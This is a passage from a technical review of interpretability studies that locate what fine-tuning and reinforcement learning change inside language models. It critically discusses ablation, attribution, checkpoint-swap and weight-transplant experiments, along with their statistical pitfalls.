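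4. Multiply the difference by the sensitivity and average over prompts:

$$S_{u \to v} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x) \cdot \Delta a_{u \to v}\right]\right|$$

If the difference for an edge is 0.5 in a direction where 𝓛 rises by 2 per unit, its score is 1. This assumes that the effect is proportional to the difference, which may not hold for large differences. Li and colleagues therefore checked the method by patching the 400 highest-scoring edges, replacing each contribution with the one from the corrupted run. This reduced performance by 79–86%, while patching 400 random edges reduced it by 44–67%. In another check, keeping only the top 400 edges and setting all other contributions to zero preserved at least 90% of the original performance.

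The selected edges matter more than random ones. But disturbing random edges also did severe damage, so a large part of the drop may come from disturbing so many connections at once. The check also covers the 400 edges only as a group, so it does not confirm the layer totals that Li and colleagues compare with the changes.

These totals were concentrated in a few layers, whereas changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers with the highest totals were often not the ones where attention changed most, nor did they closely match the drop in CKA near the output. Li and colleagues conclude that change is only weakly related to causal importance. They compared the distributions but gave no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

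One would expect a mismatch if fine-tuning reuses existing abilities. An attention head that already finds the important word in a review may be essential for classifying the review and need no change. Attribution in the fine-tuned model identifies such a head, but a comparison with the base model does not. To find the parts that produce the improvement, a researcher would have to restore the base weights one layer at a time and measure how much of the gain disappears.

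Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on one task usually harmed different tasks, and more so when the important edges overlapped. They then froze the parts that two tasks shared and trained the rest on the first task. In all nine combinations tested, the model did better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2% to 84%. The largest gain was for translation in Qwen2-0.5B after training on question answering. However, freezing any part of a model limits how much it can change, and they did not test whether freezing an equal number of other parts would help as much.

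### Training only chosen layers

If few layers are needed for learning a task, training could be cheaper and do less harm to other abilities. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, looked for the changes that matter in instruction tuning. They first fine-tuned a model, then learned a switch γ for each part i of the weight difference:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i,\text{base}} + \gamma_i\,\Delta\theta_i$$

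With γ = 1 a weight matrix keeps its change from fine-tuning, and with γ = 0 it returns to its base weights. During the search γ can take values in between, and the matrices with the highest values count as most important. The paper calls each matrix a layer, so Llama 2-7B has 224 layers by this count. The important matrices overlapped by nearly 90% between three instruction datasets with very different content.

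The 90% overlap is less striking than it sounds, because the study counted the top 75% of matrices as important. Two random selections of 168 matrices from 224 would share 126 on average, or 75%, compared with about 151 at 90% overlap. The training results are more useful. Freezing the least important quarter of the matrices improved performance, and training only 10–30% of the matrices worked about as well as training all of them.

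The best place to train may differ for preference tuning. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) trained only the first or last layers of Llama-3.1-8B on preferences. The table gives win rates against another model's answers on the first two tests and a score out of ten on MT-Bench:

| Layers trained | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 4.0% | 8.2% | 5.67 |
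| Last three | 4.1% | 10.4% | 6.32 |
| First layer | 14.9% | 24.8% | 7.37 |
| First three | 16.4% | 25.3% | 7.40 |

Training the first layer alone was far more effective than training the last three, and Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern. The experiment left out the middle layers, so it can't show that the first layer is the best one to train. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copied activations from a preference-tuned model into its base model and found the strongest effect in the middle layers, though only for one pair of models. The two results are compatible because training the first layer changes the input to all later layers, which can change the behaviour even if the decisive computation happens in the middle.

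For mathematics and code, Pang and colleagues chose layers by how sensitive the right answer is to their weights. They averaged the squared gradients over N examples and the d weights in a layer:

$$I_\ell = \frac{1}{N d_\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j \in \ell}\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y_i \mid x_i)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2$$

Since gradients are expensive to compute, they used the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output as a substitute. Layers with low similarity tended to have large gradients, with rank correlations of −0.76 to −0.91. ShortGPT uses a similar measure to decide which layers to delete, so the layers it would remove are much like those that Pang and colleagues leave untrained. They placed LoRA adapters only in layers with a similarity below 0.85, and got these average scores after training on mathematics:

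| Model | Maths before | All layers trained | Chosen layers trained | Common sense before | All layers trained | Chosen layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.0 | 65.8 | 66.9 | 59.1 | 43.8 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 32.0 | 25.4 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 | 55.4 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 37.0 | 46.2 |

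The gains in mathematics over training all layers are smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.7 points for the 1B model. Training fewer layers therefore made no clear difference to mathematics scores, but it seems to have preserved common-sense performance. The choice of layers also mattered, because training the same number of random layers in the 1B model gave 51.4 for mathematics and only 27.1 for common sense.

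But part of the drop in common-sense scores may come from answers in the wrong format. Guessing would average about 28% on these three tests, and Llama-3-8B scored 25.4% after training, which suggests that the grader could not read many of its answers. The same model's common-sense score rose from 32.0% to 67.4% after chosen layers were trained on code. Code is unlikely to have taught it that much about everyday life, so it probably learned to answer in the expected format.

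The layers that Pang and colleagues found most sensitive are mostly shallow or final ones, which conflicts with the advantage of middle segments in OLMo2. Results from two other selection methods also don't support a general preference for middle layers. When Zuo and colleagues ranked layers by patching, the first 10–15% were among the most important in every model family they tested, while the importance of layers at 30–60% depth varied most between tasks. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) selected half of the layers by their CKA dissimilarity. Training only those layers performed as well as training all of them and better than simple selection rules, including always choosing the middle layers.

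Many selections of about half the layers may be good enough for fine-tuning. *Aletheia* (2026) put adapters only in the layers with the largest gradients, which made training 15–28% faster with almost no additional loss on MMLU. In most of its models, half the layers accounted for more than 80% of the total gradient. The paper infers that the other half mostly pass task information through unchanged. However, a small gradient shows only that a small change to a layer would hardly affect the training loss, so the model may still fail without that layer.

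The ranking can also change during training. *GRASS* (2026) tracked the average size of each layer's gradient while fine-tuning TinyLlama and found that the most important layers differed between datasets and shifted as training went on. It therefore updates its choice of layers throughout training.

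## Testing models fine-tuned from the same base against each other

How much fine-tuning changes a layer is a poor guide to whether the finished model needs that layer. Running the same experiment on several models that share a base can give better evidence. If the base model and its fine-tuned versions all fail without the same layer, post-training probably built on a division of work among layers that pre-training had already produced. Researchers can also copy weights or attention patterns from one model into another and test whether a behaviour transfers.

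### The critical layers for mathematics before and after post-training

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed each layer in turn from eight models, four from each of two families:

| Version | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
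| Distilled from R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
| Reinforcement learning | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-SimpleRL-Zoo |

They set all of a layer's weights to zero and had the model write answers to 1,000 GSM8K problems, all of MATH-500 and 1,000 TriviaQA questions. In the Qwen models, removing layer 23 of 28 reduced mathematical accuracy most, followed by removing the layers near it. In the Llama models, removing layers 15 and 18 reduced it most. These removals cut accuracy by 60–80% in most versions. The same layers stood out at all five MATH-500 difficulty levels and in all seven subject areas.

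On TriviaQA, no layer stood out in any version, and the largest drops were only 10–30%. That range presumably leaves out the first layers, because Qwen could no longer write coherent text without layer 1, nor could Llama without its first two layers. Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning depends on a few specialised layers, which form during pre-training and stay in the same place after post-training.

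One of the eight models, the distilled Qwen, has a different ancestry from the rest. DeepSeek made it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had produced by training Qwen2.5-7B further on a large body of mathematical text. Comparing it with Qwen2.5-7B therefore combines the effects of distillation and the extra pre-training. Layer 23 stayed critical after both, which makes the result slightly stronger. If the layer had lost its importance, either could have been responsible. The distilled Llama comes directly from Llama-3.1-8B, so it gives a cleaner test of distillation alone.

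Song and colleagues, who compared the same two Llama models, suggest that distillation spreads reasoning over more layers. Both groups could be right, since the distilled model could tolerate the loss of deep layers slightly better and still show sharp drops at layers 15 and 18. Nepal and colleagues judge the similarity from plots and report no measure of it. A rank correlation between the base and distilled models' layer-by-layer drops would show how much the pattern had changed.

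### What the removed layers were doing

All three tests used generation scoring, which avoids a weakness in Song and colleagues' comparison of tasks, but they differ in how much error they tolerate. The TriviaQA grader accepted the right name anywhere in the response, so a model could ramble and still be marked correct. A solution to a GSM8K problem needs several correct steps in a row. Response length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the prompts also asked some of the models, including both distilled ones, to reason before answering trivia questions.

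The published examples of failed solutions suggest a problem with arithmetic. In one question, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. Without layer 23, the base Qwen model correctly calculated that she reads 0.4 pages per minute and set up the division of 120 by 0.4, but it got 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, the base Llama model divided 20 by 8 and got 4 instead of 2.5, then later divided 480 by 60 and got 96 instead of 8. Two examples of sound plans with wrong arithmetic can't establish that these layers are used for calculation rather than reasoning, but they match the orderly solutions with wrong products that Shrestha and colleagues found in pruned models.

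Layer 23 may not be specific to mathematics either, because Shrestha and colleagues found that removing it caused unbalanced parentheses in Qwen's code. If both groups number the layers the same way, the layer seems to matter for text in which every symbol has to be right, which includes mathematics and code but not most trivia answers.

Nepal and colleagues also removed attention and MLP blocks separately from the two instruction-tuned models. Both blocks contributed to the drop at layer 23 in Qwen and at layer 15 in Llama. At layer 18 in Llama, removing the MLP did nearly as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing attention did little. The importance of attention in layer 15 fits the finding that head L15H13 matters for arithmetic. But layer 16, which contains the other leading mathematics head, L16H21, did not stand out here, so the results of removing heads and removing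 layers agree only partly.

To explore why these layers are critical, they grouped the tokens of one long prompt into clusters according to their activations. They did this at the output of the first layer and of each later one, then measured the agreement between the first grouping C and the later grouping D with normalised mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NMI}(C, D) = \frac{I(C, D)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(C) + H(D)\right)}$$

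Here I measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, and H measures how varied each grouping is. The score is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones. On a prompt with 14 solved mathematics problems, the score fell sharply around layers 20–25 in Qwen and 13–18 in Llama. It hardly fell on a prompt with 20 trivia questions and answers. Nepal and colleagues conjecture that the critical layers relate different types of token, such as numbers and operators, to each other. They also suggest that the trivia prompt has fewer types of token to mix, in which case the contrast reflects the text rather than how the model solves problems. They call this analysis exploratory, and it uses one prompt per task.

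The main result is strong evidence that post-training did not move these dependencies to new layers. It is weaker evidence of where the improvement from post-training came from. Versions of a model share most of what pre-training put into their weights, and Zhao and colleagues exchanged a fifth of the layers between two versions with almost no effect on MMLU scores. Models this similar would probably depend on much the same layers, even if small changes in every layer had made one of them much better at mathematics. Locating the improvement requires moving parts between versions or comparing parts smaller than layers.

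### Heads that choose between the prompt and stored knowledge

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads in base and instruction-tuned models. They gave the models prompts that contradict a well-known fact, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". A model can continue with "basketball", following the prompt, or with Messi's actual sport, which it learned in pre-training. Earlier work had found context heads, which favour the answer in the prompt, and memory heads, which favour the answer learned in pre-training.

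Instruction tuning made the models much less likely to follow the false sentence on its own. The base models followed it in 65–87% of cases, and the tuned ones in only 22–37%. But when the prompt supported the same falsehood with a coherent passage, both kinds of model followed it at least 88% of the time.

To find the heads behind this choice, Pandere and colleagues calculated how strongly a small change in each head's output would shift the lead of one answer over the other. They compared the highest-ranking heads in the base and tuned models with the Jaccard index:

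$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of ten heads have nine in common, they contain 11 different heads between them, so J is 9/11, or 0.82. With eight in common, J is 8/12, or 0.67. They used the same index for the strongest connections between parts of the model, which they found with a version of edge attribution patching. The table also shows what happened when they disabled the top five context heads:

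| Model | Follows the false sentence, base → tuned | Change after disabling context heads, base (points) | Same, tuned (points) | Overlap of top heads | Overlap of top 50 connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | −31 | −10 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | −41 | −12 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | −83 | −34 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Disabling random heads from the same half of the model changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. The important heads also stayed at about the same depth. Their median layer moved from 24 to 22 in Llama and from 32 to 31 in Qwen, and stayed at 28 in Gemma. Pandere and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning adjusts the strength of existing heads instead of bringing new ones into use.

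The drops were smaller in the tuned models, but those models also followed the false sentence less often to begin with. As a share of the starting rate, the drop was 46% in the base Llama and 38% in the tuned one, 64% and 55% in Qwen, and 95% and 92% in Gemma. The tuned models therefore depended on their context heads almost as much as the base models did for their remaining tendency to follow the prompt.

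The connections seem to have changed more than the heads, but this depends on how many are compared. Among the ten strongest connections, the overlap was 0.67 in all three families, similar to the overlap of the heads. Among the top 1,000, it was 0.35–0.47. A model has a few hundred heads and 87,000 to 390,000 connections, so it isn't obvious how many of each to compare. Many connections are also close in importance, so small changes can reorder them, which may reduce the overlap.

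### Swapping attention between successive checkpoints

Two versions of a model may behave differently even if they rely on the same heads. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for the cause by swapping parts between checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. They used Tulu-3-8B, which builds on the Llama-3.1-8B base, and OLMo-2-7B. The developers of both models published checkpoints after each stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

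Gupta and colleagues studied caving, in which a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly switches to a wrong option when the prompt hints at it, for example with "I think the answer is B." They located the responsible attention heads by replacing their outputs with those from a run without the hint. Some of these heads, the readers, attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option. Restoring the outputs of others, the writers, reverses many wrong answers, but these heads usually attend elsewhere. The main writer in Llama-3.1-8B is L17H24, the same position as the decision head that Sun and colleagues found in Llama-3.

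They first tested whether the weights of these heads explained why Tulu's fine-tuned checkpoint caved more than its base when both used a chat format. Copying the base model's Q and O weights for three readers and three writers into the fine-tuned checkpoint changed its caving rate only from 80% to 81–82%. In the other direction, copying the MLPs of the fine-tuned checkpoint's first two layers into the base raised its caving rate from 21% to 57%. The heads therefore seem to have existed before post-training and to have become active in chat because of changes elsewhere in the model. Fine-tuning the base on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none with a misleading hint, was enough to raise its caving rate to that of the full fine-tuned model.

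The final stage, reinforcement learning, further strengthened the effect of hints. To find out how, Gupta and colleagues ran each checkpoint with the attention patterns that the other produced on the same prompt, in six middle layers just below the reader heads. These were layers 10–15 in Tulu and 12–17 in OLMo. The patterns determine where every head attends, but all other computation still used the receiving checkpoint's own weights. If S is the average rise in the wrong option's probability caused by the hint, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

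$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

If the hint raises the wrong option's probability by 0.30 in one checkpoint and 0.36 in the other, and the swap lifts the first to 0.34, M is 0.04/0.06, or 0.67. The two figures in each cell are for the two directions of the swap:

| Layers swapped | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 0.72 and 0.73 | 0.61 and 0.62 |
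| The three reader layers | −0.29 and −0.27 | 0.53 and 0.52 |
| Layer 17, with the main writer | 0.68 and 0.64 | no separate writer layer |
| Six middle layers and layer 17 | 0.88 and 0.89 | no separate writer layer |
| 20 random sets of six other layers | all between −0.3 and 0.3 | all between −0.3 and 0.3 |

Swapping the middle layers moved most of the difference, and the models still answered correctly when there was no hint. The random sets show that disturbing six layers is not enough to cause this effect. Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the middle layers must move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control. But in the first round of controls, two random sets in Tulu that happened to include layer 17 moved 0.63 to 0.74, as much as the middle layers. The researchers then excluded layer 17 and drew the 20 new sets in the table.

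That exclusion is reasonable because layer 17 contains the main writer, but they made it after seeing results on the same questions. The experiment is good evidence that the difference passes through layers 10–17 in Tulu, but it does not single out layers 10–15. The values of M also can't be treated as each layer's share of the difference, because those for the middle layers and layer 17 add up to about 1.4. Layer 17 probably receives much of its information from the middle layers, so either swap can change the same signal.

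The samples were also small, with 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo. On two other kinds of hint, the swap moved 0.48 to 0.78 of the difference in the three cases where the difference was measurable. One random control in Tulu reached 0.47.

Swapping in only the donor's queries transferred 54% to 57% of the difference in OLMo and 46% to 50% in Tulu. Much of the change from reinforcement learning therefore seems to lie in the middle layers' queries, although in Tulu the keys and values also contributed.

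### The prompt format can reverse a comparison

Gupta and colleagues also found that the prompt format can reverse the apparent effect of tuning on caving when a base model is compared with its tuned version. With a chat-formatted prompt, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B never caved, while the instruction-tuned version caved in 47.5% of cases. With plain text, the base version caved in 75.1% of cases and the tuned version in 58.4%. The base model rarely answered correctly in the chat format, leaving only 40 questions that both versions got right without the hint, compared with 173 in plain text.

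Pandere and colleagues gave both versions identical plain text, which makes their comparison fair but tests the tuned models outside their normal format. Nepal and colleagues used prompts suited to each version, so any difference between their models could have come from the prompts. However, they found the same critical layers despite the different prompts, which makes their result more convincing.

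### Channels that follow language more than subject

In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to locate abilities by comparing sibling models' activations on the same text. They looked at channels, which are the individual numbers that a matrix or other trained part of the model outputs. For each channel i, they averaged the difference between two models over all the answer tokens T:

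$$\Delta a_i = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left|a_{i,t}^{(1)} - a_{i,t}^{(2)}\right|$$

Their main pair was the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They repeated the comparison with mathematics and science problems in 11 languages and each time selected the 1% of channels that differed most, or 17,505. No single layer or type of matrix dominated the selection. If the selected channels belonged to a subject, mathematics in English and in Arabic should share many of them. The published overlaps show something else:

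| Texts compared | Same language | Same subject | Channels shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English mathematics, English science | Yes | No | 67.6% |
| Arabic mathematics, Arabic science | Yes | No | 80.9% |
| English mathematics, Arabic mathematics | No | Yes | 25.3% |
| English science, Arabic science | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| English mathematics, Arabic science | No | No | 21.0% |
| English science, Arabic mathematics | No | No | 31.3% |

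Two random selections of channels would share 1%. When the language differs, the average overlap is 26% whether or not the subject matches. When the language matches but the subject differs, most of the channels are shared. The table mainly shows a separation between languages, although Jin and colleagues describe the channels for different abilities as "naturally disentangled". The same pattern appeared when they compared the general model with Qwen's coding model.

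Part of this separation may come from the vocabulary. About 9% of the model's channels are the final scores for each token, and the two models' scores for Arabic tokens are likely to differ more when the text is in Arabic. The ranking also uses absolute differences, which favours channels whose activations are always large. This may explain why even different subjects in different languages share a quarter of their selected channels.

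The results for Llama-2-13B also suggest that the subject of the text has little effect on which channels are selected. Jin and colleagues compared three fine-tuned versions with the base model, using mathematics, science and code in English. In each comparison, the selections for different subjects shared 82–89% of their channels.

They also argue that the channels for an ability remain stable across fine-tuned models. For the same ability, the channels that separated Qwen's mathematics model from the general one overlapped substantially with those that separated the coding model from the general one. But both comparisons include the general model, so a channel in which that model is unusual would appear in both sets even if the mathematics and coding models had nothing special in common.

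Few of the selected channels were among those with the largest weight changes. For the four combinations in the table, the top 1% of channels by activation difference and the top 1% by weight difference overlapped by only 3.8–5.6%. The activations of many selected channels may have differed mainly because their inputs from earlier layers differed.

### Transplanting the selected channels

Jin and colleagues then tested whether the channels could carry an ability from one sibling to another. The mathematics model had lost much of the general model's performance on science questions in languages other than English and Chinese. They selected channels using science text in nine such languages and moved the weights that produce those channels part of the way towards the general model's:

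$$\theta_i^{\text{merged}} = \theta_i^{\text{maths}} + \lambda\left(\theta_i^{\text{general}} - \theta_i^{\text{maths}}\right)$$

With λ = 0.4, the transplant changed 4.73% of the model's weights. A simpler method, task arithmetic, applies the difference to all the weights. They also tried a short round of fine-tuning on 1,500 examples per subject and language, with and without a transplant:

| Model | Mathematics, English and Chinese | Science, nine other languages |
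|---|---|---|
| General model (donor) | 78.0% | 25.5% |
| Mathematics model (recipient) | 88.2% | 12.3% |
| Recipient with selected channels | 87.4% | 16.0% |
| Recipient with task arithmetic | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| Recipient with fine-tuning only | 81.2% | 16.7% |
| Recipient with selected channels and fine-tuning | 85.0% | 19.2% |

Transplanting the selected channels closed 3.7 points of the 13.2-point gap between recipient and donor, with little loss in mathematics. For the last row, Jin and colleagues transplanted a larger share of the weights, 11.35%, and got better results in both subjects than with fine-tuning alone.

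The science questions come from GPQA, which gives four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The donor averaged no better than that, and the recipient scored far lower, which suggests that the recipient often failed to give an answer the grader could read. The transplant may therefore have helped the model respond properly in Arabic or Korean without giving it any scientific knowledge. That would also fit the overlap table, where the channels mostly follow language.

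The experiment lacks two controls that could decide this: transplanting the same number of random channels, and transplanting channels selected with mathematics text in the same nine languages. If the mathematics channels raised science scores as much as the original ones did, the selection would not be specific to science.

A second transplant combined three models fine-tuned from Llama-2 for mathematics, science and code. The merged model averaged 41.8% over the three subjects, compared with 38.4% for the best single model. This time, however, the selection covered 90% of the channels for each ability, and task arithmetic did almost as well, with 41.6%. The result shows that these models merge well, but not where their abilities are.

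### Resetting layers after reinforcement learning

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, took a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning, even though the training rewarded it for wrong answers. They restored the base model's weights in some of its layers. Other researchers had suggested that the model saw some benchmark questions during pre-training, which is called contamination, and that reinforcement learning helped it recall the answers.

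Yan and colleagues selected questions that the model had answered wrongly before the training and correctly after it, and treated these as leaked. They then reset the MLPs in layers 18–20, which their other tests had linked to recalling answers, or those in layers 21–22. In another version of the test, they kept the trained weights only in chosen layers and reset the others:

| Model | MATH-500, leaked questions | MinervaMath, leaked questions |
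|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78% | 50% |
| After reinforcement learning | 98% | 88% |
| After, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| After, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Only layers 21–22 keep their training | 80% | 32% |

Resetting layers 18–20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. Keeping the trained weights only in layers 18–20 gave 42% on MinervaMath, less than before training, so these layers are not sufficient for the improvement. Yan and colleagues do not report resetting three layers elsewhere in the model, such as 8–10. Without that control, it is possible that resetting any three layers could cause similar drops.

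The untrained model answered 78% of the leaked MATH-500 questions correctly, although the selection was supposed to contain only questions it had got wrong. Many of those first failures must have been due to bad luck or differences in how the tests sampled answers. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found something similar with 29 GSM8K problems that a smaller Qwen mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved them in 23.5% of single attempts and solved every one at least once in 64 attempts. A switch from wrong to right is therefore weak evidence that a model has acquired an ability or recovered a memorised answer.

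Du and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to track what reinforcement learning changed in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The changes were small, were larger in layers nearer the output, and mostly concerned formatting, such as breaks between steps. When they added the features strengthened by training to layer 27 of the original model, the share of correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy changed much less when the grader ignored format. If training had similar effects on the models that Nepal and colleagues tested, it probably would not have moved their critical layers for mathematics much. Longer training had a larger effect on accuracy regardless of format, raising it from 30.0% to 40.8%.

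The layer resets had a different effect on LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems that the model is unlikely to have seen. Accuracy on the questions that had switched from wrong to right was 70% in every condition, and it varied more on the questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that layers 18–20 help recall leaked answers and are not needed for general reasoning. The difference may also come from the choice of questions, especially if few had switched. Either way, the result from the contaminated benchmarks does not locate an improvement in mathematical ability that carries over to new problems.

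## How localisation results mislead and how to check them

Many of the doubts raised so far, such as whether resetting any three layers would have lowered the scores as much, come from a few faults that can affect any experiment on a model's parts. Some of these faults make unimportant parts look important, and others hide the importance of parts the model uses.

### Choosing what replaces a removed part

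A head always adds some vector to the residual stream, so an experimenter who disables it has to choose a replacement. Most use zero, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that this value is arbitrary and need not be neutral. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 when a statement in the prompt is true and 2 when it is false. The average, 3, favours neither answer. Zero is below the average, as the activation for a false statement is, but three times as far from it. Zeroing the neuron therefore acts as a strong signal that the statement is false, and gives later layers a value that never occurred in training. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, use this reasoning to argue that the standard kinds of ablation weaken or even reverse a signal by an amount the experimenter doesn't control.

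Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or enters a state that no real prompt produces. Only deletion reflects how important the part is. The common replacements have different drawbacks:

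| Ablation | What replaces the part's output | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Can be far from any normal value |
| Mean | The average over many prompts | Keeps whatever the part does on every prompt |
| Resample | The output from a random other prompt | Brings in information about that prompt |
| Counterfactual | The output from a matched prompt without the key information | Needs matched prompts, which are hard to write for open-ended tasks |
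| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm | Needs training for every part and task |

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, searches for the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction, Mₐ(x) is its prediction with the part's output fixed at a, and 𝓛 measures the difference between them. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the part carried about the current prompt. If one of the first three does more harm than the optimal constant, the excess must therefore be spoofing.

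Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median head or MLP block, replacing its output with the optimal constant did 11% as much harm as using zero, 33% as much as using the mean and 18% as much as using a resampled value. The choice of replacement also changed the ranking of parts. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the older methods where matched prompts exist, was 0.59 for zero, about 0.83 for both the mean and resampling, and 0.91 for the optimal constant.

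GPT-2 may be unusually sensitive to the choice between zero and mean ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) disabled the 1% of units most associated with each of several grammatical patterns. In Llama, Mistral and three other models, the damage from zero and mean ablation had a correlation of at least 0.988 across patterns, because the average activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, where many averages are far from zero, the correlation was 0.54. These correlations compare the damage to different patterns, so they don't show that both methods would rank the units alike. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that even in GPT-2 Small, zero, mean and swap ablation all ranked the first layer's MLP block as the most important part for recalling facts.

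The choice of replacement value matters far more when researchers keep a few parts and replace all the others than when they replace only those few. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), results from the three common replacements differed by at most seven points when experimenters replaced the parts that a prediction needed. When they kept only those parts, the prediction survived in 33% of cases if they set the others to zero, but in only 3% if they used resampled values. Zeros also disable the parts that work against the prediction, which makes the kept parts look more sufficient than they are.

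Causal tracing has a similar problem, because the noise on the subject's name is itself a kind of replacement. In GPT-2 XL, the noise made the effect of restoring attention layers look more spread out. When Li and Janson used an optimal constant instead, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas with noise no five-layer range recovered more than 20.2%. The average for ranges centred on layers 15–23 fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant.

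Mean ablation isn't always the better choice. *Thinking Sparks!* reports a pilot test on a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model in which mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of heads. If a head does much the same thing on every mathematics prompt, replacing its output with the average over such prompts preserves most of its effect. It is safest to repeat the main result with at least two kinds of replacement and trust only the model components that matter under all of them.

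A programming error can distort results more than a poor choice of value. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of coding the same head ablation, which intervened at different points in the attention block. The incorrect version came from existing code that nobody had checked. The effects measured with the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the versions shared none of their top five heads. One safeguard, which Shihab and colleagues used for every result, is to run the editing code with an edit that changes nothing and confirm that the scores stay the same. Another is to remove all the heads in several different orders, as *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) did, and confirm that every order ends at the same score.

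### Self-repair can hide a part's importance

Self-repair makes a part look less important than it is, which is the opposite of spoofing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, demonstrated it in a DeepMind model with seven billion weights. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced each block's output in turn with outputs from other prompts, then compared the total change in the top token's score with the block's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to that score through the residual stream.

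If nothing else changed, removing a block with a direct effect of 1.0 would lower the top token's score by 1.0, or by more if later layers also depended on the block's output. In most layers, the score fell by less than the direct effect. Some later attention blocks contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the top token's score, reduced it less. In the middle layers, these changes offset about 70% of the drop. The model was trained without dropout, so training with missing parts can't be the reason.

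Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where the first term is the change in the right token's score and the second is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the score falls by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it even exceeded the loss.

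Part of the compensation for a removed head comes from normalisation rather than from other heads or neurons. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by its own size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so this division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Zero ablation changes the stream's size most, so they advise replacing the head's output with something other than zeros or holding the divisor at its normal value.

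Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. In their account, some neurons and heads always oppose the signal from an earlier part, and removing that part merely ends the opposition. They describe the contribution of such a counterweight r as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here λ is the strength of the earlier signal. It is 1 normally, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when the signal is reversed. With own = 0.1 and γ = −0.5, the counterweight contributes −0.4 in the intact model and 0.1 when the signal is removed. The answer's score recovers by 0.5, even though the same rule determines the counterweight's contribution in both cases.

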